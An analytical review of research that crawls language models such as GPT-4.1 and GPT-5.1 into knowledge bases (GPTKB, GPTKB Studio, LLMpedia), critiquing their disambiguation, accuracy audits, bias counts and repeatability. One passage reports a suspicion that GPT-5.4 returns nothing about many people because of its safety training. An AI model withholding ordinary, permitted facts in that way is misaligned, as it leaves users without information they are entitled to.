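Both of these crawls identified an entity by its name. This causes problems when two things share a name, such as the German city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's film *Munich*. If the prompt gives only the name "Munich", the model will probably describe the city, and the film's facts may never appear or may end up on the city's page. The opposite problem arises when one thing has several names. For example, GPTKB has a page called *Vannevar Bush's 1945 report 'Science, the Endless Frontier'*, with that whole phrase as the entity's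 name.

Cleaning up after the crawl can combine two names for one thing, but it cannot easily separate two things whose facts are already mixed together. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, therefore do this work during the crawl. In their GPTKB 2.0, each entity has an identification number, a name, a one-sentence description and a list of other names. The facts and descriptions come from GPT-5.1, while a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, recognises the named entities and groups names that refer to the same entity. The knowledge base describes what GPT-5.1 contains, a model OpenAI has since replaced, but its structure depends partly on GPT-5-mini's output.

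Suppose that GPT-5.1 has just produced the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich). The program handles the new name in four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini decides from the whole triple whether "Munich" is a named entity. The context matters, since "01099" is a postcode in one triple and a band in another.
2. The program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini sees their descriptions and either picks one, answers that none of them fits, or answers that it is unsure. The city of Munich does not fit, because a city cannot be an actor's notable work.
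3. If none fits, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity, in this case a film.
4. GPT-5-mini uses this description to compare the new entity with others that have exactly the same name. This second check is for names like "Faculty of Law", which belongs to 309 separate entities.

When the program later asks for facts about the film, it includes the description, so the model knows which Munich it means.

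The GPTKB website shows these decisions. Its page for *Science, The Endless Frontier*, Bush's science report, shows that the only existing candidate when the crawl reached the report was Bush himself, and GPT-5-mini correctly classed the report as new. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives another example, "The Big Apple", which the program matched to New York using a triple that contrasts it with the Emerald City.

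The new method merged 2.3 million names into 1.6 million entities, including 128 names for the United States alone. Without this method, the same facts would have given the eurozone 365 members. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30 members, more than the real 21, because it sometimes lists a country and its government separately.

In samples of 100 cases each, the program was right 98 times when it matched identical names and 91 times when it matched different ones. Its mistakes are often subtle, such as merging two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived a century apart. In a trial without the second check, the knowledge base contained further duplicates of the matched entity in 22 of 100 cases.

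| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Relations after merging | 567,000 | 381,000 | 208,000 |
| Classes after merging | 4,715 | 32,000 | 66,500 |
| Duration | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost of requests | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

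The smaller size of GPTKB 2.0 does not mean that GPT-5.1 knows less than GPT-4o-mini. Only about 1 million of the crawl's 47.7 million requests asked for facts, and nearly all the others sorted the answers. Matching new names to existing entries is also slow because the program cannot process every name at once. If it looked up "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same moment, it would find no entry for either and create two for the same city. The program therefore holds back similar new names until it has dealt with the first. When the crawl ended, it had asked about only 1 million of the 1.6 million entities. The rest appear only in facts about other entities.

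A mistake in one of GPT-5.1's descriptions could easily spread to the facts that follow, because the program includes the description when it prompts the model for facts. For example, GPT-5.1 described Bush's report as a landmark 1945 report by Vannevar Bush. If it then answers that the author is Bush and the year 1945, it may only be repeating the prompt, though the information still came from GPT-5.1.

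### GPTKB Studio

Each of these three crawls was run once, with one model and in one language. GPTKB Studio, a web tool from November 2026, lets anyone run a smaller crawl. The user chooses a model, a topic, a starting entity and a language, and can limit the cost, time, number of entities and number of steps (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026, *GPTKB Studio*). The tool uses the method of GPTKB 2.0 but asks the model only about entities relevant to the topic. It follows *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025), which found that crawls on a narrow topic often end by themselves.

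The largest crawl reported by Giordano and colleagues covered Germany and started from Berlin. It used Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, for every step and ended by itself after 6.3 days with 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples.

Their tests also show that telling entities apart slows the crawl. Crawling the open model Llama 3.3 70B on ancient Babylon took about four and a half hours with the new method and 42 minutes without it, mainly because the new method needs about eight times as many requests per triple. It produced 5,191 triples instead of 9,533, largely because it doesn't ask about the same entity again under another name.

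The merging was less accurate than in GPTKB 2.0. In a sample of 61 merges from all the test crawls, 78% were correct, although with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 66 to 89%. Most of the wrong merges combined related but distinct things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the Babylonian sun god Shamash. The user can choose a more cautious setting, which raised accuracy from 73 to 87% but left the Babylon crawl with 1,104 entities instead of 662. No setting avoids both wrong merges and missed ones, so the number of entities in a crawl depends partly on the setting.

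### Epistemic twins

The group behind GPTKB calls this kind of knowledge base an epistemic twin, meaning a large, human-readable approximation of what a model knows or believes. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) argues that benchmarks and studies of a model's internal workings are both limited because researchers have to know what they are looking for before they can find it. Researchers can build a twin without a prior hypothesis and search it afterwards. According to Giordano and colleagues, the paper also argues that twins should eventually accompany models as a standard auditing aid.

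A crawl largely avoids availability bias because it can turn up entities, such as Theodore Hesburgh, that no one thought of beforehand. It is also cheap. Hu and colleagues put the cost of the first crawl at about $0.0001 per correct triple, compared with $0.01 to $0.15 for earlier automated knowledge bases. But calling the result a "twin" implies a closer likeness than the method can guarantee, because the researchers still choose what kind of answer counts and where the crawl may go.

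The restriction to named entities is probably the most important of these choices. LMCRAWL's test subjects included the donkey and the maple, but GPTKB's prompt tells the model to return an empty list for any subject that isn't a named entity. A model may know a great deal about donkeys, but almost none of it will appear under that heading, though some may appear in facts about particular people, places or books. The format also excludes knowledge that doesn't fit into a short triple, such as how to prove a theorem or why a war began.

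The language of the prompts also affects what a crawl collects. The three large crawls used English prompts, and Ghosh and colleagues found that 91.5% of the content of version 1.5 was in English. The effect of using another language is hard to predict. In GPTKB Studio, Gemma 4 26B produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco when prompted in Spanish and 51,200 when prompted in English. GPTKB 2.0 is stricter than its predecessors because its prompt for recognising names asks for English named entities in Latin script. If GPT-5-mini follows that instruction, the crawl never queues a person whose name appears only in Japanese characters, however many facts GPT-5.1 could produce about them.

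## What did the crawl of GPT-4.1 find?

The crawl of GPT-4.1 produced 100 million triples describing 6.1 million entities, roughly one in five of which is a person. Ghosh and colleagues audited the resulting knowledge base, GPTKB v1.5, by counting its contents and checking samples of triples against the web. Some of their results describe GPT-4.1, while others mostly reflect how the crawl worked.

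### People and places

The two largest classes are "person" and "human", which the merging step did not combine. Together they have 1,200,692 members. Films and companies come next with about 123,000 each, followed by books, songs, fictional characters, albums, cities and villages. In Wikidata, people make up only 10% of the entries. GPTKB also has many relations that require an opinion, such as "notableWork", which appears in 1.5 million triples, and "notableFor", which appears in almost a million.

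Ghosh and colleagues call the number of persons a lower bound, but some errors also inflate it. At least 2% of all entities are duplicates under another name, and when Hu and colleagues had a model judge look for entities on the web, it could not verify 11.3% of them.

Americans account for 31.5% of the stated nationalities but 4.3% of the world's population, and Britons for 12.4% but 0.8%. Together with Canadians and Australians, they make up half of the stated nationalities. Indians account for 3.6% and Chinese people for about 1%. The United States also has 32% of the cities and 22% of the companies in the crawl.

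These shares don't depend much on how often GPT-4.1 states a person's nationality, because the crawl has about as many nationality triples as persons. They may well depend on the language of the prompts, which was English. Crawls of other models have the same imbalance. GPT-4o-mini produced 119,000 Americans and 3,000 Chinese people, and a count of GPT-5.1's crawl gives 86,000 for the USA and 1,000 for China. But those crawls also used English prompts, so comparing them can't separate the models' knowledge from the effect of the prompts.

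Ghosh and colleagues found little sign of a slant on American politics. They sorted relations into positive ones, such as awards, and negative ones, such as convictions. Democrats averaged 0.359 positive facts each and Republicans 0.361, while negative facts were rare for both (0.0042 and 0.0056). This method compares only the kinds of fact, so it would miss a slant in the wording.

### Why there is so little science

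GPT-4.1 proposed the knowledge base's top categories, which included science, mathematics, engineering and technology alongside the humanities and the arts. In a random sample of 1,000 entities, 60.0% belonged to the humanities and 23.8% to the arts, but only 0.2% to science and none to mathematics. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model has a twofold worldview, in which how it organises knowledge differs from the knowledge it holds.

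The restriction to named entities explains much of this more simply, since it excludes prime numbers and photosynthesis but includes minor novelists. A physicist counts as a person, and may well be classified under the humanities too. The crawl also contains thousands of plants and animals, which presumably belong to another category, such as the environment (1.9%). The 0.2% is therefore a poor measure of how much science GPT-4.1 knows.

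The same caution applies to private information. Ghosh and colleagues found phone numbers for two subjects and an email address for one, and describe the model's knowledge as well filtered. But the prompt asked for general facts about a subject, never for contact details. Testing whether GPT-4.1 could reveal a phone number would require asking for one, so the audit does not guarantee privacy.

The cause of the crawl's findings on language is less clear. Of the paths that lead from an English entity to a non-English one, only 22.6% later return to English, and for Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew the figure is below 10%. Ghosh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model stores knowledge in separate clusters for each language. The pattern may instead arise because a prompt containing a Japanese name tends to produce an answer with more Japanese names, regardless of how the model stores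 the facts.

### Asking ChatGPT about itself

A crawl would be unnecessary if a model could describe its own knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT three questions about what it knows and compared its answers with counts from the crawl.

| Question | ChatGPT's answer | Count in the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| How many individual persons do you know? | None, or "millions to billions" depending on the meaning | 1,200,692 |
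| Do you know more males or more females? | More males | 1.16 females for every male |
| Do you know more about Chinese or Canadian entities? | Probably Chinese | 3.29 Canadian for every Chinese |

They judged the first answer uninformative and the other two false. ChatGPT said it had no built-in count of people by gender. It based both comparisons on how much public text there is about each group, which is a guess about the training data that anyone could have made. The crawl does better on the first question because it collects people one at a time and a database then counts them.

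For the other two questions, the counts are less decisive than they appear in the table. The ratio of 3.29 matches the nationality figures, 3.3% Canadian and about 1% Chinese, so it seems to cover only people. In the same crawl, China ranks fourth for cities, with 2.7%, and fifth for companies, with 4.5%, while Canada is not in the top five for either. ChatGPT's answer about "entities" is therefore wrong for people but right for cities and companies. The answers in the comparison are attributed to ChatGPT and the counts to GPT-4.1, which may have been different models.

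### Does GPT-4.1 know more women than men?

The evidence on gender is even weaker. The crawl has 196,000 triples with the value "female" and 168,000 with "male", but only about 22% of the persons have a stated gender. If GPT-4.1 mentions gender more often for women than for men, women could outnumber men in this group even if they are a minority of all the persons in the crawl.

In the audit, women outnumber men by 3.12 to 1 among politicians with a stated gender, although most politicians are men. Perhaps writers mention a politician's gender more often when she is a woman, and the model learned this pattern from their writing. Ghosh and colleagues instead attribute the surplus of women to deliberate debiasing, in which OpenAI trained the model to correct for the usual male majority. Both explanations could be true, but the first is enough to explain the surplus among politicians.

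The earlier crawl of GPT-4o-mini allows a direct test, because Hu and colleagues counted gender in two ways. The gender field contained 15,000 female and 8,000 male values. But when they used software to guess gender from first names, 47% of the names were classed as male and 37% as female. First names are an imperfect guide, but they cover far more people than the gender field does, because nearly everyone has one.

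There is no such count of names for GPT-4.1, but the same reversal could easily occur. About 270,000 persons have a stated gender. In the class "person", women outnumber men by 1.31 to 1, and if that ratio held for all 270,000, women would lead by about 36,000. Men would still be the majority overall if they made up just 52% of the other 930,000 persons, those with no stated gender.

In the later crawl of GPT-5.1, the gender field has 70,000 male and 34,000 female values, according to Hu and colleagues. Both the model and the prompt had changed by then, so the cause is unclear. ChatGPT's answer that it knows more males, which the audit marks as false, may well be correct.

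### Dates near the training cutoff

The dates in the crawl are better evidence about the model. A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives the cutoff as June 2024. Ghosh and colleagues extracted 2.7 million dates from the crawl and found that the number of dates falls steeply around that time. The crawl includes 232 deaths in 2024, most of them early in the year and fewer than 20 from June onward.

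In the crawl of GPT-4o-mini, whose cutoff was in 2023, the number of triples giving a year fell from 549 for 2023 to 75 for 2024. The two crawls used the same method, and in each the drop comes where we would expect from the model's cutoff, so the method alone can't explain the timing.

More than three quarters of GPT-4.1's dates fall after 1917. Two earlier years stand out, 1753 with 2,934 dates and 1758 with 4,233. In those years Carl Linnaeus published the books that began the modern scientific naming of plants and animals, and most of the triples with those dates give the year someone first described a species.

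### Missing husbands and wives

If one person is another's spouse, the reverse is also true, so a complete knowledge base would contain both triples. In GPTKB v1.5, 65,339 of 402,333 spouse triples (16%) have their reverse, as do 23% of sibling triples. In GPT-4o-mini's crawl, only 8,000 of 318,000 spouse triples (2.5%) did.

The crawl probably caused some of these gaps. It may have stopped before it reached the second person, or stored that person under another name. More than 4,000 family triples also mix fictional characters with real people. For example, the character Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* has Eliza Hamilton as his spouse, but her page describes the historical woman.

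To find out how much the crawl had missed, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse triples without a counterpart and prompted GPT-4.1 for the missing half. The model gave the expected name in 9% of cases and no answer in 13%. In the remaining 78% it gave a wrong name. If the same 9% held for all the missing counterparts, asking again would raise completeness from 16% to

$$0.16 + 0.84 \times 0.09 \approx 0.24$$

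so most of the gap would remain. This makes it unlikely that the crawl merely forgot to ask.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric, but the test required the model to recall a name, perhaps often starting from the less famous partner. GPT-5 had a milder form of this difficulty with the reverse questions of Calderon and colleagues. The original triple may also be false. If GPT-4.1 invented a marriage when the crawl asked about one partner, there is no reason to expect it to invent the same marriage when asked about the other.

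### How a model judge checked the triples

The accuracy figures come from samples. For each sampled triple, a program searched the web for the subject and object together and passed snippets from the top five results to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The model had to label the triple true, plausible or false based on the snippets, not its own memory. The search terms left out the relation, so the snippets might mention both names without showing how they are connected.

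Of 1,000 random triples, the judge rated 75.5% true, 5.0% plausible and 19.5% false. Hu and colleagues checked 100 triples by hand and found 75% correct and 14% wrong. They could not classify the rest, mostly because the triples made no sense.

Ghosh and colleagues then collected 50 triples that they could not verify. In 32 of them, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. For example, one triple lists President William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had actually represented the 17th. Another nine had ambiguous, obscure or non-existent subjects. The last nine had dubious relations, which the researchers attribute mainly to the merging step, so up to a fifth of the apparent errors may not come from GPT-4.1.

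Accuracy ranged from 67.5% for sports to 75.7% for locations. In politics, the judge rated 72.7% of triples true, 27.3% false and none plausible. Ghosh and colleagues suggest this may reflect how polarised political debate is, but 8 and 3 out of 11 round to these percentages, so the sample may have been as small as 11 triples.

They also found no significant loss of accuracy as the crawl moved away from Vannevar Bush, even though fewer and fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata. That would be impressive if it held up, since models usually do worse on obscure subjects. But they checked only 100 triples at each step, so they could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points between two steps.

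### What "plausible" hides

For the crawl of GPT-4o-mini, the same judge rated 31% of triples true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. The older and weaker model would seem far more accurate than GPT-4.1 if they were compared only by their share of false triples.

A triple counts as plausible when the snippets fit it but don't confirm it, so a convincing invention does too. GPT-4o-mini, for example, made up a spouse for the cartoonist Jorge Cham. If five snippets about Cham's comics don't mention a marriage, the judge has no grounds for calling the triple false. The model also invented series of entities, such as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72".

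The researchers (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues) later estimated in *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web* that more than 60% of the crawl's triples were hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up. Some entities had over 100,000 triples, almost all invented. The judge had rated only 8% of triples false or implausible, and 61% plausible. If the triples it rated true really were true, at least 52 of those 61 percentage points must have been hallucinations.

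The table compares the checks of all three large crawls. "Undecided" includes triples that the judge rated plausible, and "wrong" includes implausible ones.

| Crawled model | Who judged | True | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Model judge | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Model judge | 75.5% | 5.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Person (100 triples) | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1, without descriptions | Model judge | 80.0% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
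| GPT-5.1, with descriptions | Model judge | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.1, with descriptions | Person (200 triples) | 94.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The two rows for GPT-5.1's model judge differ only in whether the judge saw the description of the subject that GPT-5.1 had written during the crawl. With a description, the judge can tell which of several people called John Martin a triple is about, a benefit that Hu and colleagues emphasise. In the longer paper on the crawl, they acknowledge that the description may also bias the judge, because a model wrote it. GPT-4.1's crawl had no descriptions, so its 75.5% is best compared with the 80.0% for GPT-5.1 without them. By that comparison, the newer crawl is only slightly more accurate.

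The choice of judge also affects the results, changing the share of triples rated false much more than the share rated true. Hu and colleagues had three models judge triples from GPT-5.1 without descriptions. Llama 4 Scout, using fixed search terms, rated 79.9% true and 19.9% false. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own searches, rated 76.2% and 83.9% true but less than 2% false. The 19.5% rated false for GPT-4.1 came from a judge with fixed search terms, so a different judge might have rated many of those triples plausible.

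### Is 75% lower than the benchmarks suggest?

GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Ghosh and colleagues compare this with the 75% from the crawl and conclude that the model's factual accuracy is lower than common benchmarks indicate. They may be right, but the two figures measure different things.

MMLU offers four answers to each question, and correcting for lucky guesses lowers the score to about 87%. The crawl's figure includes triples that make no sense. Excluding the 11 that the human checker couldn't decide, 75 of 89 were correct, or 84%. With so few triples, the true figure could be between about 75% and 90%.

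MMLU and the crawl also hardly overlap in subject matter, since much of MMLU concerns fields such as mathematics and science, which are nearly absent from the crawl. Both figures could be right, because a model can be excellent at physics and often wrong about the careers of minor politicians.

The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leading model of 2025, scored 54.5% on SimpleQA Verified, which is deliberately hard, and 75% looks high by comparison. So 75% is a reasonable estimate of how often a triple in GPTKB v1.5 is true, but the 15-point gap doesn't measure how much benchmarks overstate accuracy.

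### A million encyclopedia articles

People mostly read a model's knowledge as prose, where its accuracy might differ. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia without access to sources. They started from Vannevar Bush again and followed the links in each article to find the next subjects, until they had about a million articles.

To check an article, a model judge split it into up to ten claims. A program then searched Wikipedia for the subject, using only its name so that the article couldn't influence the search, and the judge decided whether Wikipedia supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither. In March 2026, Saeed and Razniewski reported that 74.7% of GPT-5-mini's claims about subjects on Wikipedia were verifiably true. They lowered this to 68.4% in their revised paper, with 1.2% of claims contradicted and 30.5% neither supported nor contradicted.

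They too compare their result with MMLU, and find a gap of more than 21 points. Nearly all of the gap comes from claims that can't be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia. Depending on how many of these are true, GPT-5-mini's real accuracy could be from 68 to 99%.

The share of open claims also grows with distance from the starting point. One step from Bush, Wikipedia supported 94.0% of claims and 4.0% were open. Six steps away, it supported 56.0% and 43.0% were open. The share of contradicted claims stayed at 2% or below throughout, so Saeed and Razniewski infer that the model does not produce more false claims as the subjects become more obscure.

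That inference is too generous. A short Wikipedia article contains little that could contradict a claim, so invented details about an obscure subject would mostly end up in the open group. In *LLMPEDIA*, a second paper about the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) acknowledge that the evidence cannot distinguish rare knowledge from plausible hallucination. GPT-4o-mini's "plausible" triples also looked harmless until the researchers re-examined them.

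Better sources settle some of the open claims. On the page about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and left six open, and a search of selected websites then confirmed five of the six. But that event is well documented, and for subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, the same kind of search supported 57.6% of claims and left 41.8% open, even after the researchers excluded subjects for which the search found no usable evidence.

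### Crawls of newer models

GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model, so its cutoff and error rate are mainly of historical interest. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, although developers could still use it then.

GPT-5.1, whose crawl was smaller, is the newest of the three models that Giordano and colleagues list as having a large crawl, and it too has successors. Their paper includes a crawl of the more recent GPT-6-Luna, but it covers only San Francisco and had a budget of $30. One of its errors is a triple that puts the two wings of the Transamerica Pyramid, a skyscraper in the city, near the base instead of near the top.

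## How complete and repeatable are descriptions built from prompts?

Hu and colleagues ran each of their large crawls once, and each stopped before it ran out of names. Nobody therefore knows how much more the crawls would have collected from the models, or how much the results would have changed on a second run. Smaller experiments, which are practical to repeat or run to the end, give some idea of both.

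### Splitting a topic into subtopics

In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model to state everything it could about deep learning, machine-learning systems and probabilistic methods. Instead of triples, they collected "knowledge atoms", which are single checkable statements that give a fact, explain a concept or describe a procedure. The default settings of Adam, a common training algorithm, count as a fact, while "Deep learning uses optimizers" is too general to count. Atoms can record some of the science that crawls of named entities leave out.

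The table compares the yields of four strategies for questioning Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024. A strategy's yield is the number of valid statements it produced divided by the number from four subtopics, averaged over the three topics.

| Strategy | What the program does | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| "What else?" | Asks for all knowledge points about the topic, then keeps asking for more | 0.28 |
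| Self-criticism | Shows the model its earlier statements and has it find and fill the gaps | 0.32 |
| Expert roles | Has the model answer as 3, 10 or 20 different experts | 1.42, 2.87, 4.19 |
| Subtopics | Has the model divide the topic, divide each part again, and answer questions about each of the resulting 4, 9 or 25 subtopics | 1.00, 2.15, 5.98 |

The program filters the output in three stages. It automatically merges two statements if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.92. If the similarity is between 0.70 and 0.92, a model judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, decides whether one of them is redundant. The same judge then checks every remaining statement and discards fragments, generalities and anything it labels false.

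### When the questioning stops

The program runs for at most 15 turns, each consisting of one round of questions and answers. It stops earlier if a turn adds fewer than 3 new distinct statements, if the new statements make up less than 10% of the distinct statements in that turn's output, or if they equal less than 1% of the number of distinct statements it had before the turn.

Suppose that the first answer contains 40 distinct statements and that every later answer also contains 40, with more and more repeats.

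| Turn | New statements (*n*) | Collected before (*K*) | *n*/*K* | *n*/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 10 | 64 | 16% | 25% |
| 4 | 3 | 74 | 4% | 7.5% |

The program stops after the fourth turn with 77 statements because less than 10% of the output is new. The other rules would have let it continue. The 1% rule matters more with a large collection. If the program already has 3,500 statements, it stops after any turn that adds fewer than 35, even if the model repeated nothing.

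Yang and colleagues call this state saturation, but it shows only that one way of asking has become unproductive. Asking "What else?" levelled off at a yield of 0.28, while the same model reached 5.98 with 25 subtopics, about 21 times as much. They conclude that even a very capable model needs structured questions to reach its less common knowledge.

The yields also suggest a simpler explanation, that most of the gain comes from having 25 conversations instead of one. Dividing each yield by the number of subtopics gives 0.25 for 4 subtopics, 0.24 for 9 and 0.24 for 25, so a conversation about one narrow subtopic produces about as much as a "What else?" conversation about the whole of deep learning. Because the yield per subtopic hardly fell between 4 and 25, using 100 subtopics might well have produced far more again. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit they measure depends on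 the procedure, and these figures give no sign that they had reached the model's own limit.

### What coverage measures

To compare models, Yang and colleagues questioned each one about 25 subtopics, pooled the valid statements and merged duplicates. A model's coverage is the share of this pool that it produced. Coverage averaged 27.3% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 36.9% with 70 billion and 39.0% with 405 billion.

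A model's coverage depends on which other models are in the comparison. The general version of Qwen 2.5 7B covered 57.7% of the deep-learning pool when compared only with the code-specialised version, but 38.2% when compared with two models from other developers. Coverage does not measure how much of deep learning a model knows, or how much of its own knowledge it has stated.

The three Llama models' statements overlapped surprisingly little. Their coverages would add up to 300% if they had all stated the same things, and to 100% if they had nothing in common. They add up to 103.2%, so at most about 3% of the pool came from more than one model. In the comparison between developers, the three models produced 2,674, 3,405 and 2,915 valid statements about deep learning. Merging these 8,994 statements removed only 75 duplicates, leaving a pool of 8,919.

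The three language models appear to agree on fewer than one in a hundred facts about deep learning, probably because the merging step misses most of their agreement. The judge is instructed to keep both statements if one is more specific or if they describe different aspects of a subject, so two models can explain the same idea and rarely produce a duplicate. A model's coverage is then close to its share of the total output, and it can raise its coverage by writing more sentences.

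This affects the paper's conclusions about specialised training. The code-specialised Qwen model covered less than the general one on every topic, including deep learning (42.2% against 57.7%) and probabilistic methods (34.0% against 66.7%). Yang and colleagues attribute the gap in probabilistic methods to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. But the two models' coverages again add up to about 100%. The code model produced fewer valid statements, which could also happen if it still had the knowledge but expressed less of it.

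The effect of model size is clear only for the smallest Llama model. Across the three topics, the 70-billion-parameter model produced 36% more valid statements than the 8-billion one, but the 405-billion model produced only 6% more than the 70-billion one. Replacing two phrases in the prompts with synonyms, such as "domain specialist" for "subject matter expert", changed the number of raw statements by about as much as this smaller difference. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of results for each topic. In one, the 70-billion model covers more of deep learning than the largest model (39.4% against 37.8%), and in the other it covers less (37.2% against 39.5%).

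### Whether the statements are true

The paper also reports each model's "accuracy", the share of its distinct statements that passed the judge's audit. This was 81.2%, 89.0% and 87.7% for the three Llama models in order of size. The audit prompt requires statements to be correct but provides no outside source, so the judge has to rely on its own memory, and a mistake that both models share would pass. The audit also rejects true but empty remarks, so padding its answers can lower a model's accuracy.

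Yang and colleagues checked the judge's decisions against those of machine-learning researchers, who assessed 96 statements without knowing how the judge had decided. Half of the statements had passed the audit. The researchers accepted 47 of the 48 that had passed and 9 of the 48 that had failed. They found no factual errors in the 56 statements they accepted, but they could confirm only 45 and considered the other 11 specialised but plausible.

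This is decent evidence that the judge rarely passes nonsense. But the sample had only 48 passing statements, so the true share of bad ones could be as high as about 11%, and GPT-4o-mini's "plausible" triples are a reason to be cautious about the 11 that nobody confirmed. The check also tested only the audit, not the merging step, on which coverage depends.

### Completeness against outside sources

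Facts from outside the models give a firmer standard. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski extracted facts about each entity from its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, then counted how many of these a model's triples contained. Of the 20 models they tested in September and October 2026, Gemini 3 Flash stated the largest share of the reference facts, 34.9%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 26.4%. GPT-5 Nano stated 8.9%.

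These scores change with the model's settings, but not when another model is added to the test. Claude Opus 4.6 stated 17.2% of the reference facts at its lowest reasoning effort and 30.6% at its highest. It returned an empty list for 90 of 500 entities at the lowest setting and for 15 at the highest. Its parameters were the same each time, so the lower score didn't measure everything it knew. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's share rose from 20.7% to 27.4% when the prompt suggested a larger number of facts.

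Models may also withhold information on certain subjects. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 entities of any other kind. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that its safety training makes it avoid talking about people.

The reference facts are incomplete too. Giordano and Razniewski estimate that 20 web pages contain 41% of the information in 200 pages. A score of 35% therefore means 35% of the facts in one limited collection, and a model may state many true facts that the collection lacks.

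### A hundred answers about Vannevar Bush

A description can be incomplete but repeatable if the model leaves out the same things each time. Hu and colleagues tested repeatability on the first step of their crawl by sending GPT-4o-mini the same request about Vannevar Bush 100 times.

Of the 100 answers, 52 had about 21 triples and 32 had about 38. The software could not read another ten, and the remaining six are unaccounted for. The published knowledge base has 41 triples for Bush, so the crawl apparently happened to get one of the long answers. A short one would have made his page about half as long. The prompt may have contributed to the split, since it suggests very different numbers of facts for very popular and less popular subjects, and Bush could count as either.

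The answers also varied within a group. The 52 short answers contained 79 different triples, and a typical answer included about a quarter of them. The average overlap between two answers was 0.67, counting only exact matches. Hu and colleagues note that the answers sometimes expressed the same fact in different words, so the agreement in meaning was higher.

### Ten crawls of ancient Babylon

In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski adapted GPTKB's prompts to three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. They ran the entire crawl of GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic, starting every Babylon crawl from King Hammurabi.

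They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. This doesn't guarantee ten identical crawls in practice, even though the software should always pick the most probable token at that setting. In *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026), a model run twice on the same document at temperature zero extracted 83 entities the first time and 86 the second. The authors suspect that the service running the model causes such differences.

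All 30 crawls ended by themselves, and those on the same topic were similar in size. The Babylon crawls found 1,670 entities on average, with a standard deviation of 202, or 12%. Their contents differed much more. Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of entities that two crawls had in common by the number that appeared in either, and got an average of 0.33 for Babylon. At that ratio, two crawls of 1,600 entities each would share 800 out of 2,400, so about half of the entities in one crawl recur under exactly the same name in another.

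Counting nearly identical names as well raises this share to 58.3%. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the model's knowledge is consistent but that it expresses it in different ways. Their own closer look at the first two crawls suggests that wording is the smaller part of the problem. Of 1,060 entities whose names appeared only in the first crawl, just 152 had a close match in the second. They also examined 20 missing entities by hand:

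- Five were in the second crawl under a slightly different name.
- Two were there as plain text instead of as entities.
- Three were missing because the model had left out the relation that led to them.
- Ten were missing because the crawl had never reached the entities that led to them.

One of the last ten was Yahweh. GPT-4.1-mini could surely have produced statements about Yahweh, but nothing in the second crawl led to that entity, so the program never prompted the model about it. An entity's absence from a single crawl is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks information about it.

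The number of triples per entity varied as well. Hammurabi had 14 in one crawl and 40 in another. The Celestial Bull had the same seven triples in two crawls and none in the other eight.

### Estimating what is still missing

The ten Babylon crawls averaged about 11,700 triples each, but the pool of all ten was far larger, so each crawl missed many triples that others found.

| Number of crawls containing the triple | Babylon triples |
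|---|---|
| At least 1 | 53,320 |
| At least 2 | 20,859 |
| At least 3 | 12,738 |
| At least 5 | 6,532 |
| All 10 | 1,160 |

Every crawl ran until there were no names left to ask about, but a typical one contained only 22% of the pool. Like saturation, a natural end does not show that the description is complete. The table also implies that about 3,200 triples in an average crawl, or 28%, appeared in none of the other nine, so even the tenth crawl added thousands of triples, though some were surely rewordings or inventions.

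In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much a model has yet to state. They repeatedly sent models the same request for names of theorems, kept the names they could verify on Wikipedia and two mathematics websites, and counted how often each one occurred. The larger the share of theorems that occurred only once, the more theorems the model can probably still name.

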